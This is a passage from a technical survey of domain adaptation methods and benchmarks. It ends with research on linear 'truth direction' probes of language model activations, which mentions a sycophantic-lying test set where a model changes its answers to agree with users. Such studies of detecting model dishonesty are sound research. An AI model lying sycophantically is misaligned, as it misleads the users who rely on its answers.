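
- if the label causes the features, P(φ(x) | y) should be the same in all domains;
- if the features cause the label and a hidden variable affects the features, P(y | φ(x)) should be the same;
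- if a hidden variable affects the label and some of the features, P(φ(x)) should be the same.

These are the conditions behind generalized label shift, invariant risk minimization and feature matching. Imposing the wrong one can force φ to discard useful information. Behnam and Wang measure how badly φ violates each condition and gradually give more weight to the one φ can satisfy while still predicting well. They report state-of-the-art accuracy on three DomainBed datasets (PACS, VLCS and OfficeHome), so the advantage of ordinary training may not hold against the newest methods.

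However, a feature can satisfy a condition without having a stable relation to the label. In the two-feature example, b is a fair coin in both sources, so it satisfies the third condition exactly, and its worst training error is 9%, compared with 10% for a. A procedure that selects for an achievable condition and a low worst-case error would therefore choose b. Behnam and Wang exclude this case by assuming that domains act through hidden variables and don't directly alter the link between features and label.

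### When a few labelled target examples are enough

Kostin and colleagues study what changes when a few target labels are available. In their example, a model predicts skin cancer from two groups of causes and two groups of symptoms. The source and target populations have different skin tones, which changes how one group of symptoms appears. Nobody knows whether the other group changes too. The causes alone give an invariant predictor, but if the other group of symptoms is unaffected, a predictor that also uses it is still invariant and more accurate.

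In the numerical version, x₁ and x₂ are the causes, and x₃ and x₄ are the symptoms. The label is x₁ + x₂ plus noise, each symptom is the label plus its own noise, and every noise term has variance 1. In the target, x₁, x₂ and x₃ each receive an additional shift of size t, while x₄ depends on the label as before. The table gives the mean squared error in the target for linear predictors trained on a large source sample.

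| Features used | Target error | At t = 1 | At t = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 2 + t² | 3 | 11 |
| x₁, x₂ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| x₁, x₂, x₄ | 1/2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| all four | 1/3 + t²/9 | 0.44 | 1.33 |

The best predictor for a large shift includes x₄, which is an effect of the label. For a shift below about 1.22, the best predictor uses all four features, even though x₃ is unstable.

Suppose two source domains differ only in x₁. Every feature subset that contains x₁ then passes the invariance test, and x₁ is the only feature common to all these subsets. Invariant causal prediction therefore outputs x₁ alone, the worst choice in the table. Its guarantee holds because x₁ is a cause of the label. But x₁ is only one of two causes, and its relation to the label changes when x₂ shifts. Invariant risk minimization keeps all four features because their joint relation to the label is the same in both sources,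 and nothing in the source data indicates that x₃ will shift.

A few labelled target examples can distinguish these candidates. Kostin and colleagues train one linear predictor on the source for each candidate subset, then use the target labels as follows.

1. Train a predictor on half of the labelled target examples alone, and drop every candidate that is too far from it. If none remains, use the target-only predictor.
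2. On the other half, combine the remaining candidates into a single predictor whose error is close to that of the best one.
3. Drop the candidates that are too far from this combination, and repeat the previous step until nothing changes or no candidate is left.

The first step protects against negative transfer, in this case relative to training on the target labels alone. The later steps find a good candidate if the gaps in target error between it and the worse ones are at least of order

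log(number of candidates) / n,

where n is the number of labelled target examples. Simply choosing the candidate with the lowest error on those examples may require gaps of order √(log(number of candidates) / n). For eight candidates and 100 examples, and leaving constants aside, the first expression is about 0.02 and the second about 0.14.

The guarantee also requires enough source data, limited covariate shift, and a minimum number of target examples that grows slightly faster than the number of features d. This minimum doesn't depend on how accurate the best candidate is. By contrast, learning a linear predictor from target labels alone requires on the order of d/ε examples to get within ε of the best linear predictor's error.

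For two candidates, they prove a matching lower bound. If the gap between the errors is Δ and n is below some constant divided by Δ, then for any algorithm there are problems where its error exceeds the lowest possible error by at least Δ/8, with at least a fixed probability. This holds even with unlimited source data. They don't determine whether the logarithm is necessary for more than two candidates.

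In the skin-cancer model, the gap between using all four features and leaving out x₃ is t²/9 − 1/6 for large shifts, so a larger shift makes it easier to choose between them. In simulations with only four target labels, the procedure chose well for small and large shifts but often kept unstable candidates for intermediate shifts. Using eight labels reduced the error considerably. The gap between using the causes alone and adding x₄ is always 1/2, so a larger shift doesn't make that choice easier.

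The theory covers only linear regression with the squared loss, but it doesn't require the candidates to come from a successful invariance test, which matters for real data. When Kostin and colleagues tried to predict the expression of one gene from others in the same network, invariant causal prediction accepted no subset of predictors, probably because many variables were unobserved. They instead took all 512 subsets as candidates and used the target labels to choose among them.

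## How the methods perform in benchmarks, and choosing among them without target labels

Kostin and colleagues used a few target labels to choose among candidate predictors. Unsupervised adaptation has no target labels, but users still have to choose a method and its settings, such as the number of components to keep or the weight on the domain loss. Lalou and colleagues checked how the original papers chose settings for the methods in their benchmark, SKADA-Bench. The paper on Transfer Component Analysis tuned them with labels from part of the target data, the one on Subspace Alignment used cross-validation on the source, and several others describe no procedure. Users without target labels should not expect to reach the accuracies obtained by tuning on them.

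### How SKADA-Bench tests a method

The benchmark covers 20 "shallow" methods, which adapt fixed features, and seven methods that train a neural network. It has four simulated datasets, one each for covariate, label, conditional and subspace shift, and eight real ones with 51 source–target pairs in total. Three of the real datasets contain images, two contain text, two contain tabular data on mushrooms and possible phishing websites, and one contains recordings of brain activity. For the shallow methods, pretrained networks first turn the photographs and texts into features, and PCA reduces these to 50 or 100 dimensions.

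Lalou and colleagues choose the settings by *nested cross-validation*:

1. Split the source and target data at random into a training part (80%) and a test part (20%).
2. Split the training part again in the same way, into a smaller training set and a validation set.
3. For each combination of settings, run the adaptation method on the smaller training set and compute a tuning score that uses no target labels. Average the score over five such splits.
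4. Retrain with the best-scoring settings on the whole training part, and measure accuracy on the target test part.
5. Repeat everything for five outer splits, or only one for the neural networks, which take longer to train.

They also run the procedure using accuracy on the target validation set as the tuning score. Nobody could do this in practice, but comparing the two runs helps distinguish a method that doesn't work from one with the wrong settings.

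The label-free results are still slightly optimistic because, for each method, Lalou and colleagues chose the tuning score that gave the highest average target accuracy on the real datasets, which requires target labels.

The choice of classifier after adaptation also matters. On the simulated covariate shift, logistic regression trained on the source classifies 80% of target points correctly, and reweighting by estimated densities raises this to 88%. A support vector machine with a Gaussian kernel reaches 88% without reweighting, and reweighting doesn't improve it. A flexible classifier can fit both domains at once, so the weighting of source examples matters less.

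### Results when the subspace assumption holds

The simulated subspace shift is the fairest test of the subspace methods because it is built to have a shared projection. The table shows target accuracy with both kinds of tuning.

| Method | Tuned without target labels | Tuned with target labels |
|---|---|---|
| source-only training | 19% | 19% |
| Subspace Alignment | 11% | 13% |
| PCA on the pooled data | 15% | 19% |
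| Transfer Subspace Learning | 20% | 86% |
| Transfer Component Analysis | 62% | 58% |
| training on the target | 98% | 98% |

Subspace Alignment is the wrong method for this shift, since it has no good setting, even when target labels are used to choose one. Its only parameter is the number of components, which can only be one or two for data in a plane. With one component, it keeps the direction of greatest variance in each domain, which may not be the shared diagonal. With two, it does little more than recentre and rotate the data.

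Transfer Subspace Learning has a setting that works well, but it wasn't the one with the best label-free score. The chosen setting was probably two components, which again only rotates the plane and leaves the classifier unchanged. The appendix supports this, since the method's accuracy there matches that of source-only training to two decimal places on all four simulated datasets, with each of three classifiers.

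Without target labels, Transfer Component Analysis is the only one of the four methods that clearly beats source-only training, but its 62% accuracy is not much better than the 50% expected from random guessing. The drop to 58% with target labels is probably noise, because the method's accuracy had a standard deviation of 20 points in a similar run in the appendix.

The low scores in the table are informative because, with two classes, reversing every prediction turns 19% accuracy into 81%. Reversing the predictions of Subspace Alignment would give 89%, more than any method reached without target labels. We would need only a handful of target labels to notice that the predictions should be reversed.

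### A demonstration with much higher scores

The same methods score higher in the demonstration by Bueno and colleagues, which uses data with this kind of shift. Transfer Component Analysis scores 80%, Transfer Joint Matching 90% and Transfer Subspace Learning 96.25%.

The last figure should not count as unsupervised adaptation, because the classifier was probably trained with the target labels. The script replaces target labels with placeholders when it fits the other methods, but it fits Transfer Subspace Learning with the real ones. The projection doesn't use them (Gnassounou, Flamary and colleagues, *Source code for skada._subspace*). After the projection, however, the pipeline removes only examples with placeholder labels before it trains the classifier (Gnassounou, Flamary and Kachaiev, *Source code for skada.base*). The target points would therefore stay in the training data, and the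 script then measures accuracy on those same points. A later change makes the library hide target labels by default (YanisLalou, 2025, *Add automatic target label masking to prevent data leakage*).

The other two scores don't have this problem, but the demonstration is much easier than the benchmark. Its script sets the number of components to one, the correct value, which label-free tuning seems to have missed for Transfer Subspace Learning. It also uses a single small sample. All its scores are multiples of 1.25%, which is consistent with a test on 80 points. Lalou and colleagues adjusted the noise in the benchmark to make the problem harder. scikit-adaptation's *Comparison of DA classification methods* warns that intuitions from synthetic examples may not carry over to real datasets.

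### Results on real data

The next table gives target accuracy in per cent on the eight real datasets, with label-free tuning. Linear optimal transport, in the second-to-last row, treats both domains as Gaussian and applies the linear map that turns the source distribution into the target one while moving the points as little as possible. Like CORAL, it matches covariances without choosing a subspace.

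| Method | Office-31 | Office-Home | Digits | News | Reviews | Mushrooms | Phishing | Brain signals | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| source-only training | 65 | 56 | 54 | 59 | 70 | 72 | 91 | 55 | 65 |
| Subspace Alignment | 65 | 57 | 56 | 88 | 67 | 78 | 89 | 53 | 69 |
| PCA on the pooled data | 62 | 48 | 51 | 77 | 69 | 78 | 90 | 54 | 66 |
| Transfer Subspace Learning | 63 | 48 | 45 | 63 | 69 | 45 | 89 | 26 | 56 |
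| Transfer Component Analysis | 4 | 2 | 7 | 61 | 61 | 49 | 48 | 26 | 32 |
| CORAL | 65 | 57 | 62 | 73 | 70 | 72 | 92 | 62 | 69 |
| linear optimal transport | 66 | 57 | 64 | 82 | 70 | 76 | 91 | 61 | 71 |
| training on the target | 89 | 80 | 96 | 100 | 73 | 100 | 97 | 64 | 87 |

Linear optimal transport has the best average rank of the shallow methods, but it closes only about a quarter of the performance gap between training on the source and training on the target. The news documents account for half of its gain and nearly all of the average gain from Subspace Alignment.

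Lalou and colleagues recommend linear optimal transport, CORAL, pooled PCA and Subspace Alignment as safe defaults when the type of shift is unknown. The table supports this for the two covariance-matching methods, which never fall below source-only training on its datasets. It gives weak support for pooled PCA, which loses eight points on Office-Home and is ahead on only two of the eight datasets. All of the recommended methods except pooled PCA can reduce accuracy if the class proportions change. On the simulated label shift, source-only training and pooled PCA both get 85%, while linear optimal transport gets 73%, CORAL 70% and Subspace Alignment 68%.

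Tuning explains part of the difference between the methods. Subspace Alignment and linear optimal transport would both average 72.6% if they were tuned with target labels. Without those labels, Subspace Alignment loses 3.5 points and linear optimal transport loses 1.7. CORAL, which has almost nothing to tune, loses less than half a point.

Nonlinear mappings had larger gains and losses. On the news documents, one form of optimal transport that uses the source labels reached 97% accuracy, compared with 59% for source-only training. On the product reviews, another form lowered accuracy from 70% to 62%. Lalou and colleagues attribute such losses to changes in the class proportions. The reviews also leave little room for improvement, since training on the target gives only 73%. On nine of the twelve pairs of product types, accuracy differs by at most three points between source and target training.

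Reweighting mostly left accuracy unchanged. Lalou and colleagues suspect that the source doesn't cover the target in the image datasets, and that tuning therefore favours nearly equal weights, which amount to no adaptation.

### Why Transfer Component Analysis collapsed

On the images, Transfer Component Analysis does no better than guessing, which would give about 3% on Office-31, 1.5% on Office-Home and 10% on the digits. Choosing better among the available settings would not fix this, because even tuning with target labels gives only 4%, 2% and 11%. Yet in tests by Baktashmotlagh and colleagues, it did slightly better than no adaptation on photographs of office objects.

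The search covered seven numbers of components and two values of μ, but only one kernel with a fixed width. If the width is far too small, each input has almost no similarity to any other, so new inputs get features close to zero.

The library's code has a more basic problem. The method's features come from the leading eigenvectors of a matrix of the form (KLK + μI)⁻¹KHK, which generally isn't symmetric. The code by Gnassounou and colleagues passes this matrix to a routine for symmetric matrices, which reads only half of the entries and treats the other half as their mirror image. The routine therefore generally doesn't return the eigenvectors that define the method.

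Transfer Subspace Learning has a similar problem. The benchmark used the version with linear discriminant analysis, which looks for directions that keep the class means far apart compared with the overall spread. But the code divides the variance of the class means by the total variance and minimises the ratio, so it favours directions in which the class means are close together. This would fit the 26% on the brain signals, where there are four classes and the search could keep at most 100 of 253 dimensions. Minimising the ratio may do no harm on the simulated subspace shift, where the small clouds of one class lie along the sides of the other and the class means matter less.

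If the benchmark ran the same code, the poor results of these two methods are only weak evidence against the methods as originally defined, and no evidence about whether real datasets have a shared subspace. Testing the methods as defined would require rerunning the benchmark with corrected code.

### Neural networks gain on images and lose on brain signals

Lalou and colleagues tested the neural networks on four of the real datasets, using raw data instead of fixed features. The table again shows target accuracy after tuning without target labels.

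| Method | Digits | Office-31 | Office-Home | Brain signals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| source-only training | 85% | 77% | 58% | 54% |
| Deep Adaptation Networks | 86% | 75% | 56% | 53% |
| Deep CORAL | 93% | 77% | 59% | 54% |
| DANN | 90% | 79% | 59% | 41% |
| DeepJDOT | 90% | 82% | 62% | 54% |
| minimum class confusion | 93% | 83% | 66% | 53% |
| training on the target | 98% | 96% | 83% | 56% |

The gains on digits are substantial, but on the photographs the best method is still 13 to 17 points below training on the target. That method, minimum class confusion, penalises predictions that are split between classes on target images, and doesn't compare the features of the two domains. Lalou and colleagues take the results on images as support for a nonlinear version of the subspace assumption, in which the network separates an object's identity from the style of the picture. The higher accuracy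 is compatible with this, but minimum class confusion would also raise accuracy for other reasons, such as by moving the decision boundary away from dense groups of target images.

If tuned with target labels, Deep CORAL would reach 82% on Office-31 and 63% on Office-Home, about five points above source-only training. Tuning without target labels loses nearly all of this gain. These figures come from a single outer split, so differences of a few points may be due to chance.

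For the brain signals, the source and target are two recording sessions with the same person, with 288 examples each. A network trained on the target itself gets only 56%, two points more than source-only training, so the main obstacle for the networks is probably the lack of data, and not the shift. Linear optimal transport on hand-designed features gets 61%.

DANN's accuracy dropped 13 points there, and using target labels to choose its hyperparameters recovered only one of them. The search included a weight of 0.001 on the domain loss, which should leave DANN close to source-only training, so the drop probably comes from something else in the training setup. Lalou and colleagues describe DANN as hard to validate and sensitive to its setup.

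### Six ways to score a model without target labels

The benchmark compares six label-free tuning scores. Lalou and colleagues evaluated each score by its correlation with target accuracy over all methods, datasets and inner splits. Accuracy on target validation labels has a correlation of 0.98.

- *Circular validation* (correlation 0.71) adapts from source to target and predicts the target labels. It then treats these predictions as true labels and adapts back from target to source. The score is the share of source labels recovered on the way back.
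- *Importance weighting* (0.56) is the accuracy on labelled source data, with each example weighted by Pₜ(x) / Pₛ(x).
- *MixVal* (0.34) blends pairs of target inputs and gives each blend a label based on the model's predictions for the originals. The score is how often the model predicts that label for the blend. Blends within a predicted class test whether the class forms a dense cluster, and blends across classes test the boundary between them.
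- *Deep embedded validation* (at most 0.06) is importance weighting on the features φ(x), with a correction that makes the estimate less noisy.
- *Prediction entropy* (at most 0.06) measures how uncertain the model is about target inputs. Less uncertainty counts as better.
- *Soft neighbourhood density* (at most 0.06) measures how similar the predictions for different target inputs are to each other, to see whether they form dense groups.

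Circular validation was the best score for 10 of the 20 shallow methods. It requires training everything twice, so Lalou and colleagues left it out for the neural networks.

Even the correlation of 0.71 overstates how useful the score is for tuning, because it pools all datasets, and some are much easier than others. A score that was high on every phishing model and low on every digit model would correlate well with accuracy but wouldn't help choose between two models for the same digits. The pool also contains complete failures, such as Transfer Component Analysis on images. Circular validation detects these because, if the features have lost all information about the classes, adapting back to the source can't recover the source labels either. Choosing between two models that both fit the source well is harder. Lalou and colleagues report that when either of the two best measures gave a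 score close to 1, target accuracy ranged from 50% to 100%.

A poor choice of settings hurts some methods more than others. Three shallow methods lost up to ten points when their settings were chosen with label-free scores instead of target labels. Lalou and colleagues suggest this may be because these methods have more parameters or are more sensitive to them. Hu, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Reliable Model Selection for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, argue that a selection method should above all avoid picking the worst candidate model. On the simulated subspace shift, Transfer Subspace Learning scored 20% with the chosen setting and 86% with a better one from the same search.

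### Why no score can check the label relation

In the two-feature example, a is right 90% of the time in both domains, while b is right 95% of the time in the source and 5% in the target. Suppose we want to choose between a classifier that outputs a and one that outputs b without target labels. Four of the six scores are easy to calculate.

| | Classifier on a | Classifier on b |
|---|---|---|
| importance weighting | 42% | 72% |
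| deep embedded validation | 90% | 95% |
| circular validation | 90% | 95% |
| prediction entropy (lower is better) | 0.47 bits | 0.29 bits |
| true target accuracy | 90% | 5% |

All four scores select b. Importance weighting selects it by the widest margin, because it puts most of the weight on disagreements between a and b, where b matches the source labels more often than a does. Deep embedded validation computes the weights from the features. Each feature alone has the same distribution in both domains, so every weight is 1 and the score equals the source accuracy.

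Circular validation can also give a perfect score of 100% to a classifier with 0% target accuracy, as the interval example of Zhao and colleagues shows. Their sliding map swaps the two classes on the way to the target, so every target prediction is wrong. The same map swaps them again on the way back, so all the source labels come back correctly.

A better label-free score would not solve the problem. As the first section showed, the available data would be the same if b were the reliable feature in the target. Any label-free score, including the two missing from the table, depends only on these data and the model, so it gives the classifier on b the same value whether that classifier's target accuracy is 5% or 95%. A score can therefore reliably reflect target accuracy only if a further assumption rules out one of these two cases. For instance, importance weighting relies on the assumption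 of covariate shift, and entropy relies on the assumption that a confident model is usually correct.

### Other benchmarks

According to Lalou and colleagues, three earlier benchmarks that select settings without target labels show that deep adaptation methods achieve much lower accuracy when tuned under realistic conditions. Two of them concern images, including *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Musgrave, Belongie and Lim, 2021). The third, *Deep Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for Time Series Classification* (Ismail Fawaz, Del Grosso and colleagues, 2023), concerns time series.

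*Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation* (2022) added unlabelled data to most of the datasets in WILDS, a benchmark of shifts from actual applications, such as tissue images from different hospitals. Methods that use unlabelled data, including those that match features, had limited success on these datasets.

*Better Practices for Domain Adaptation* (2023) compares label-free tuning scores in two further settings. In source-free adaptation, the source data are no longer available when adaptation begins, and in test-time adaptation, the model adapts while in use. Tuning without target labels caused difficulties in both settings and in ordinary unsupervised adaptation. According to the paper, the habit of tuning on target test labels has led to too much optimism about the field's progress.

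The benefit of adaptation also depends on the starting network. *UDA-Bench* (2024) trains and evaluates several adaptation methods in one framework, varying the architecture, the amount of unlabelled data and the pretraining data. Adaptation helped less with more advanced architectures, and the methods made poor use of the unlabelled data.

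## Shared representations from large-scale pretraining

Many current systems take φ from a model pretrained on a large, general dataset instead of training it for a particular pair of domains. They freeze φ, train a small classifier on its features with labels from one domain, and use that classifier in another. Lalou and colleagues prepared their photographs and texts this way before testing the shallow methods. No domain head or invariance penalty acts on φ, so whatever the domains share in feature space is a by-product of pretraining.

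### Contrastive pretraining transfers without matching the domains

Shen, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Connect, Not Collapse*, pretrain an encoder on unlabelled images from both domains with a contrastive loss, where each pair consists of two altered versions of the same image. They then train on the source labels. (Their theory freezes the encoder at this point, while their experiments fine-tune it.)

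Their explanation depends on how often the alterations, such as tight crops and colour changes, make images from two different groups look alike. A tight crop of a clock photo may resemble part of a clock sketch or part of a butterfly photo. It is less likely to resemble part of a butterfly sketch, because both the subject and the style would have to change.

Suppose the source domain is sketches and the target domain is photos, with one image per class in each domain. Suppose also that two images form a "similar" pair with relative frequency 10 if they are the same image, 4 if they differ only in class, 3 if they differ only in domain, and 1 if they differ in both. For the version of the loss that Shen and colleagues analyse, the best features are the leading eigenvectors of the matrix of these frequencies.

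| Pattern | Clock sketch | Butterfly sketch | Clock photo | Butterfly photo | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| constant | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 18 |
| domain | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 10 |
| class | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 8 |
| class, reversed for photos | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 4 |

An encoder with three features drops the last pattern. It keeps the domain pattern, which separates sketches from photos perfectly, so the features of the two domains don't match at all. But the domain pattern is constant among sketches, so a classifier trained on sketches relies on the class pattern, which also labels the photos correctly.

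Swapping the 3 and the 1 makes a clock photo pair with a butterfly sketch more often than with a clock sketch. It also swaps the last two eigenvalues, so the encoder keeps the reversed pattern instead of the class pattern, and the classifier gets every photo wrong. Source labels can't reveal the problem because the two patterns are identical on sketches.

Shen and colleagues prove a general version for any number of classes, with random pairs. It requires that alterations most often change neither class nor domain, less often change only one of them, and least often change both. Under this condition, the target error of a linear classifier trained on the source shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of images per class and domain. Another linear classifier can identify the domain from the same features, with an error that also shrinks as n grows.

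Feature matching therefore fails for φ as a whole, and the label relation cannot be compared across domains because no feature value occurs in both. But both halves of the subspace assumption hold for the class pattern alone, and a model trained on the source learns this pattern without a matching term.

The next table gives target accuracy on four image benchmarks, with the same strong alterations for every method.

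| Dataset | Source-only | DANN | Contrastive pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| DomainNet (average of 12 pairs) | 37.7% | 45.8% | 44.9% |
| Living-17 | 63.3% | 71.3% | 75.1% |
| Entity-30 | 52.5% | 57.5% | 62.0% |
| STL-10 to CIFAR-10 | 57.4% | 55.2% | 75.4% |

On DomainNet, a classifier distinguishing the domains had 8% error with the contrastive features and 14% with DANN's. Features that matched across domains would give 50% error, so DANN's were also far from matching. Contrastive pretraining did about as well as DANN even though its features matched less.

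Shen and colleagues estimated how strongly the alterations connect two groups of images by training classifiers to distinguish altered images of one group from those of the other. A higher error means a stronger connection. On DomainNet, the error was 33% for groups that differed only in class, 27% for groups that differed only in domain and 25% for groups that differed in both. This order narrowly satisfies the condition. Ratios of these errors explained 78% of the variation in target accuracy relative to the worst source for each target. That fit has two free parameters and only 12 data points. Computing the ratios also requires target labels, so practitioners cannot check the condition in unsupervised adaptation.

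An experiment on Living-17 gives more direct evidence. Pretraining only on images whose domain was easiest to recognise lowered target accuracy by 4 to 16 percentage points compared with random subsets of the same size. These images probably do the least to connect the domains.

### Ordinary training can learn the right features and weight them badly

The DANN that Johansson and colleagues tested had good features, but its classifier used them poorly. Two papers from 2022 found something similar in normally trained networks.

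*Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) studies Waterbirds, a dataset of land birds and water birds pasted onto photographs of land or water. The background matches the type of bird in 95% of training images. A network pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on this dataset was 73.8% accurate on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. When the birds were shown on plain grey, it was 93.7% accurate on the worse of the two bird types. When the background matched in every training image, the first accuracy fell to 38.4%, but the second was still 94%. The network had learned to recognise the birds, but its last layer gave too much weight to the background.

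Their remedy, *deep feature reweighting*, has three steps:

1. Train the whole network in the ordinary way.
2. Freeze everything except the last layer, and discard that layer.
3. Train a new last layer by logistic regression on a small labelled set in which all the groups are equally common.

| Dataset | Worst group before | Worst group after | Average before | Average after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
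| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| CelebA (hair colour) | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| MultiNLI (sentence pairs) | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| CivilComments (toxic comments) | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

Average accuracy fell because it weights each group by how common it is in the training data, where the unstable feature is useful. The worst-group results are similar to those of group distributionally robust optimisation, which trains the whole network to do well on its worst group and needs group labels for all the training data. Last-layer retraining needs group labels only for the small balanced set.

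The balanced set provides information that the source data lack. In the two-feature example, suppose φ keeps both a and b, and the new last layer is trained on data in which b is right half the time. The layer then relies on a and errs on 10% of cases in both domains. Retraining it on more source data would produce the classifier that relies on b again. The full φ satisfies neither half of the subspace assumption, while a satisfies both. Labels from outside the source distribution are enough to select a, but feature matching would not help because b matches as well as a does.

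Retraining the last layer can't recover a feature that the network never learned. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this on images with a handwritten digit above a photograph of a car or truck, where the photograph determined the label. The retrained layer could classify the photographs with high accuracy when the digit agreed with the label in 99% of training images, but not when it agreed in all of them. Retraining also does little to change the preference of ImageNet networks for texture over shape. On images where the two conflict, it raised the share of decisions based on shape from 21% to 34%, while a network trained from scratch on images without their original texture reached 81%.

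Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2022), in *Domain-Adjusted Regression*, ran a similar test on the DomainBed benchmarks. They fine-tuned a network on the training domains, froze its features, and then "cheated" by training a linear classifier on labelled data from all domains, including the test domain. Accuracy was roughly 10 to 15 percentage points higher than with the best existing methods. It was usually close to the accuracy of a whole network trained on all domains, although the gap was about 5 points on a few domains. Training the classifier in the same way on pretrained features without fine-tuning did not ensure good results, so the size of the pretrained model alone doesn't explain the gain.

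A single linear classifier on these features is therefore accurate in all the domains, so the joint error λ is small. Finding that classifier required labels from the test domain.

Rosenfeld and colleagues propose to do without those labels by adjusting each domain separately. Their method, domain-adjusted regression, solves

minimise Σ loss(βᵀΣₑ^(−1/2)x, y) over β, summed over the training domains e,
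subject to: the average features of each domain give every class the same probability.

Here x are the frozen features, and Σₑ is their covariance matrix in domain e. Multiplying by Σₑ^(−1/2) whitens the features, as in CORAL. The constraint is meant to make the unknown mean of the test domain irrelevant. The method estimates the test covariance from unlabelled test data if there are any, and otherwise uses an average over the training domains.

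The method matches covariances but does not change the encoder or require one φ to produce equal distributions. After the adjustment, the best classifiers for the separate domains became more alike, and removing the whitening lowered accuracy, so a limited form of matching was useful here. The method assumes that the domains are different transformations of a shared representation whose relation to the label is stable. The two-feature example violates this assumption, so whitening fails there, as CORAL does.

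### Truth directions and the problem of negation

Language models also supply frozen features. A *probe* is a small classifier, usually linear, trained on a model's *activations*, the vectors the model computes at each layer while it processes a text. If the probe predicts whether a statement is true, its weight vector is called a *truth direction*. Most studies report AUROC, the probability that a random true statement gets a higher score than a random false one. It is 1 for perfect separation, 0.5 for guessing and 0 if the order is completely reversed.

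In *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), Marks and Tegmark reported truth directions that carried over between datasets. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares some of their results with those of a classifier given only the wording. Probes trained on both "larger than" and "smaller than" comparisons of numbers reached 97% accuracy on Spanish–English translations, where the wording classifier got 49%. Probes trained only on "larger than" and tested on "smaller than" had 7% accuracy for a 13-billion-parameter model and 55% for a 70-billion-parameter model. The wording classifier got 0%, presumably because the pairs of numbers that make one kind of statement true make the other false.

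Similarly, probes trained on affirmative statements, such as "Berlin is the capital of Germany", often fail on negated ones. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, in *Truth is Universal* (2024), explain this with a two-dimensional subspace. One direction, G, separates true from false statements of both kinds. The other, P, also separates them, but with opposite signs for affirmative and negated statements.

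In a simplified form, let t be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let s be 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The part of the activation that depends on truth is then

t · G + t · s · P.

A probe trained on affirmative statements learns the direction G + P. If G and P are perpendicular, its score is

t · (‖G‖² + ‖P‖²) on affirmative statements,
t · (‖G‖² − ‖P‖²) on negated ones.

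It works on negated statements if G is longer than P, performs at chance if they are equally long, and reverses every answer if P is longer.

If half the statements of each kind are true, the position along P has the same distribution for affirmative and negated statements, but its relation to truth reverses between them. P is therefore the counterpart of feature b, while G satisfies both halves of the subspace assumption. Feature matching can't distinguish G from P. Bürger and colleagues distinguish them by training on labeled statements of both kinds.

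The classifier in *Truth is Universal* was right in 93.8% of cases across 52 realistic scenarios in which the model produced the statements. An earlier version scored 95%, against 79% for ordinary logistic regression, according to a summary of the paper. A reader asked whether G might be a mixture of other features that would stop varying together under some new shift. The researchers replied that they could not rule this out.

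*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) finds that the account depends on the layer. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a probe trained on simple affirmative statements separated true ones from false ones almost perfectly from layer 4 onwards. On negated statements, the probe's AUROC was about 0 in layers 4 to 10, but the probe worked well in the middle layers. At layer 7, P explained about 38% of the variation related to truth and G about 10%, so the formula above predicts a reversal. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, each explained about 33%, and G dominated in later layers. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional subspace reflects a transitional stage in the model's processing.

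*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) reports a single truth dimension in a smaller model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, for facts the model knows. This result may reflect the same late stage, since the analysis uses the layer where truth is easiest to read. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) proposes that transfer to negated statements depends more on the language model than on the type of probe. Choosing a good layer is not always enough, since Poulis and colleagues found that transfer also got worse as statements required more steps of counting or arithmetic.

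### Testing probes in other domains

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested larger changes than negation, using Llama-3.3-70B and five kinds of truth: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. Probes had an AUROC above 0.95 within each kind, and those trained on one kind also worked well on the others. They scored only about 0.55 on *sycophantic lying*, where the model changes its answer to agree with the user, and similarly low when the prompt asked the model to pretend to be dishonest and true statements counted as lies. A probe trained on that last dataset scored about 0.28 on ordinary truths, though some reversal is unsurprising because the labels were redefined.

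A probe trained on all the domains together did well on each one. Ying and colleagues infer that general truth directions exist and that training on a single domain fails to find them.

*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2025) reaches a more pessimistic conclusion. The paper uses probes to predict whether a model's own answer is correct on seven question-answering datasets. The probes transferred between sets of general-knowledge questions, but transfer mostly failed for biology and mathematics. Training on six datasets and testing on the seventh still lost substantial AUROC. Even the best combination of the six other probes, fitted with labels from the seventh dataset, did worse than a probe trained directly on that dataset.

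The papers' results conflict less than their conclusions do. Ying and colleagues trained their successful joint probe with labels from every test domain, while the six-dataset probe had no labels from the seventh dataset. When Azizian and colleagues trained on all seven, the probe did only slightly worse than separate probes. Both papers therefore suggest that the joint error is fairly small and that the harder problem is finding the good classifier without target labels. Poulis and colleagues cite earlier work in which training on more than 40 datasets improved transfer, so six may be too few.

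A probe can transfer between tasks whose activations form separate clusters, as long as the direction that separates the classes is similar in each cluster. Azizian and colleagues suggest that probes fail because of this clustering, but the contrastive features of Shen and colleagues also separate the domains and still transfer, so separation alone can't be the reason.

The usual measure of that similarity, the cosine between two probes' weight vectors, can be misleading. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) finds that the directions for three tasks are mostly near-perpendicular, yet a direction fitted to science questions improved accuracy on TruthfulQA by 4.8 to 12.9 percentage points in three models. Ying and colleagues weight the cosine by the covariance of the test data, so that directions in which the activations hardly vary have little effect. For example, the weight vectors (1, 5)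 and (1, −5) have a cosine of −0.92, but if the two coordinates are uncorrelated and have variances of 1 and 0.0001, the weighted cosine is 0.995.

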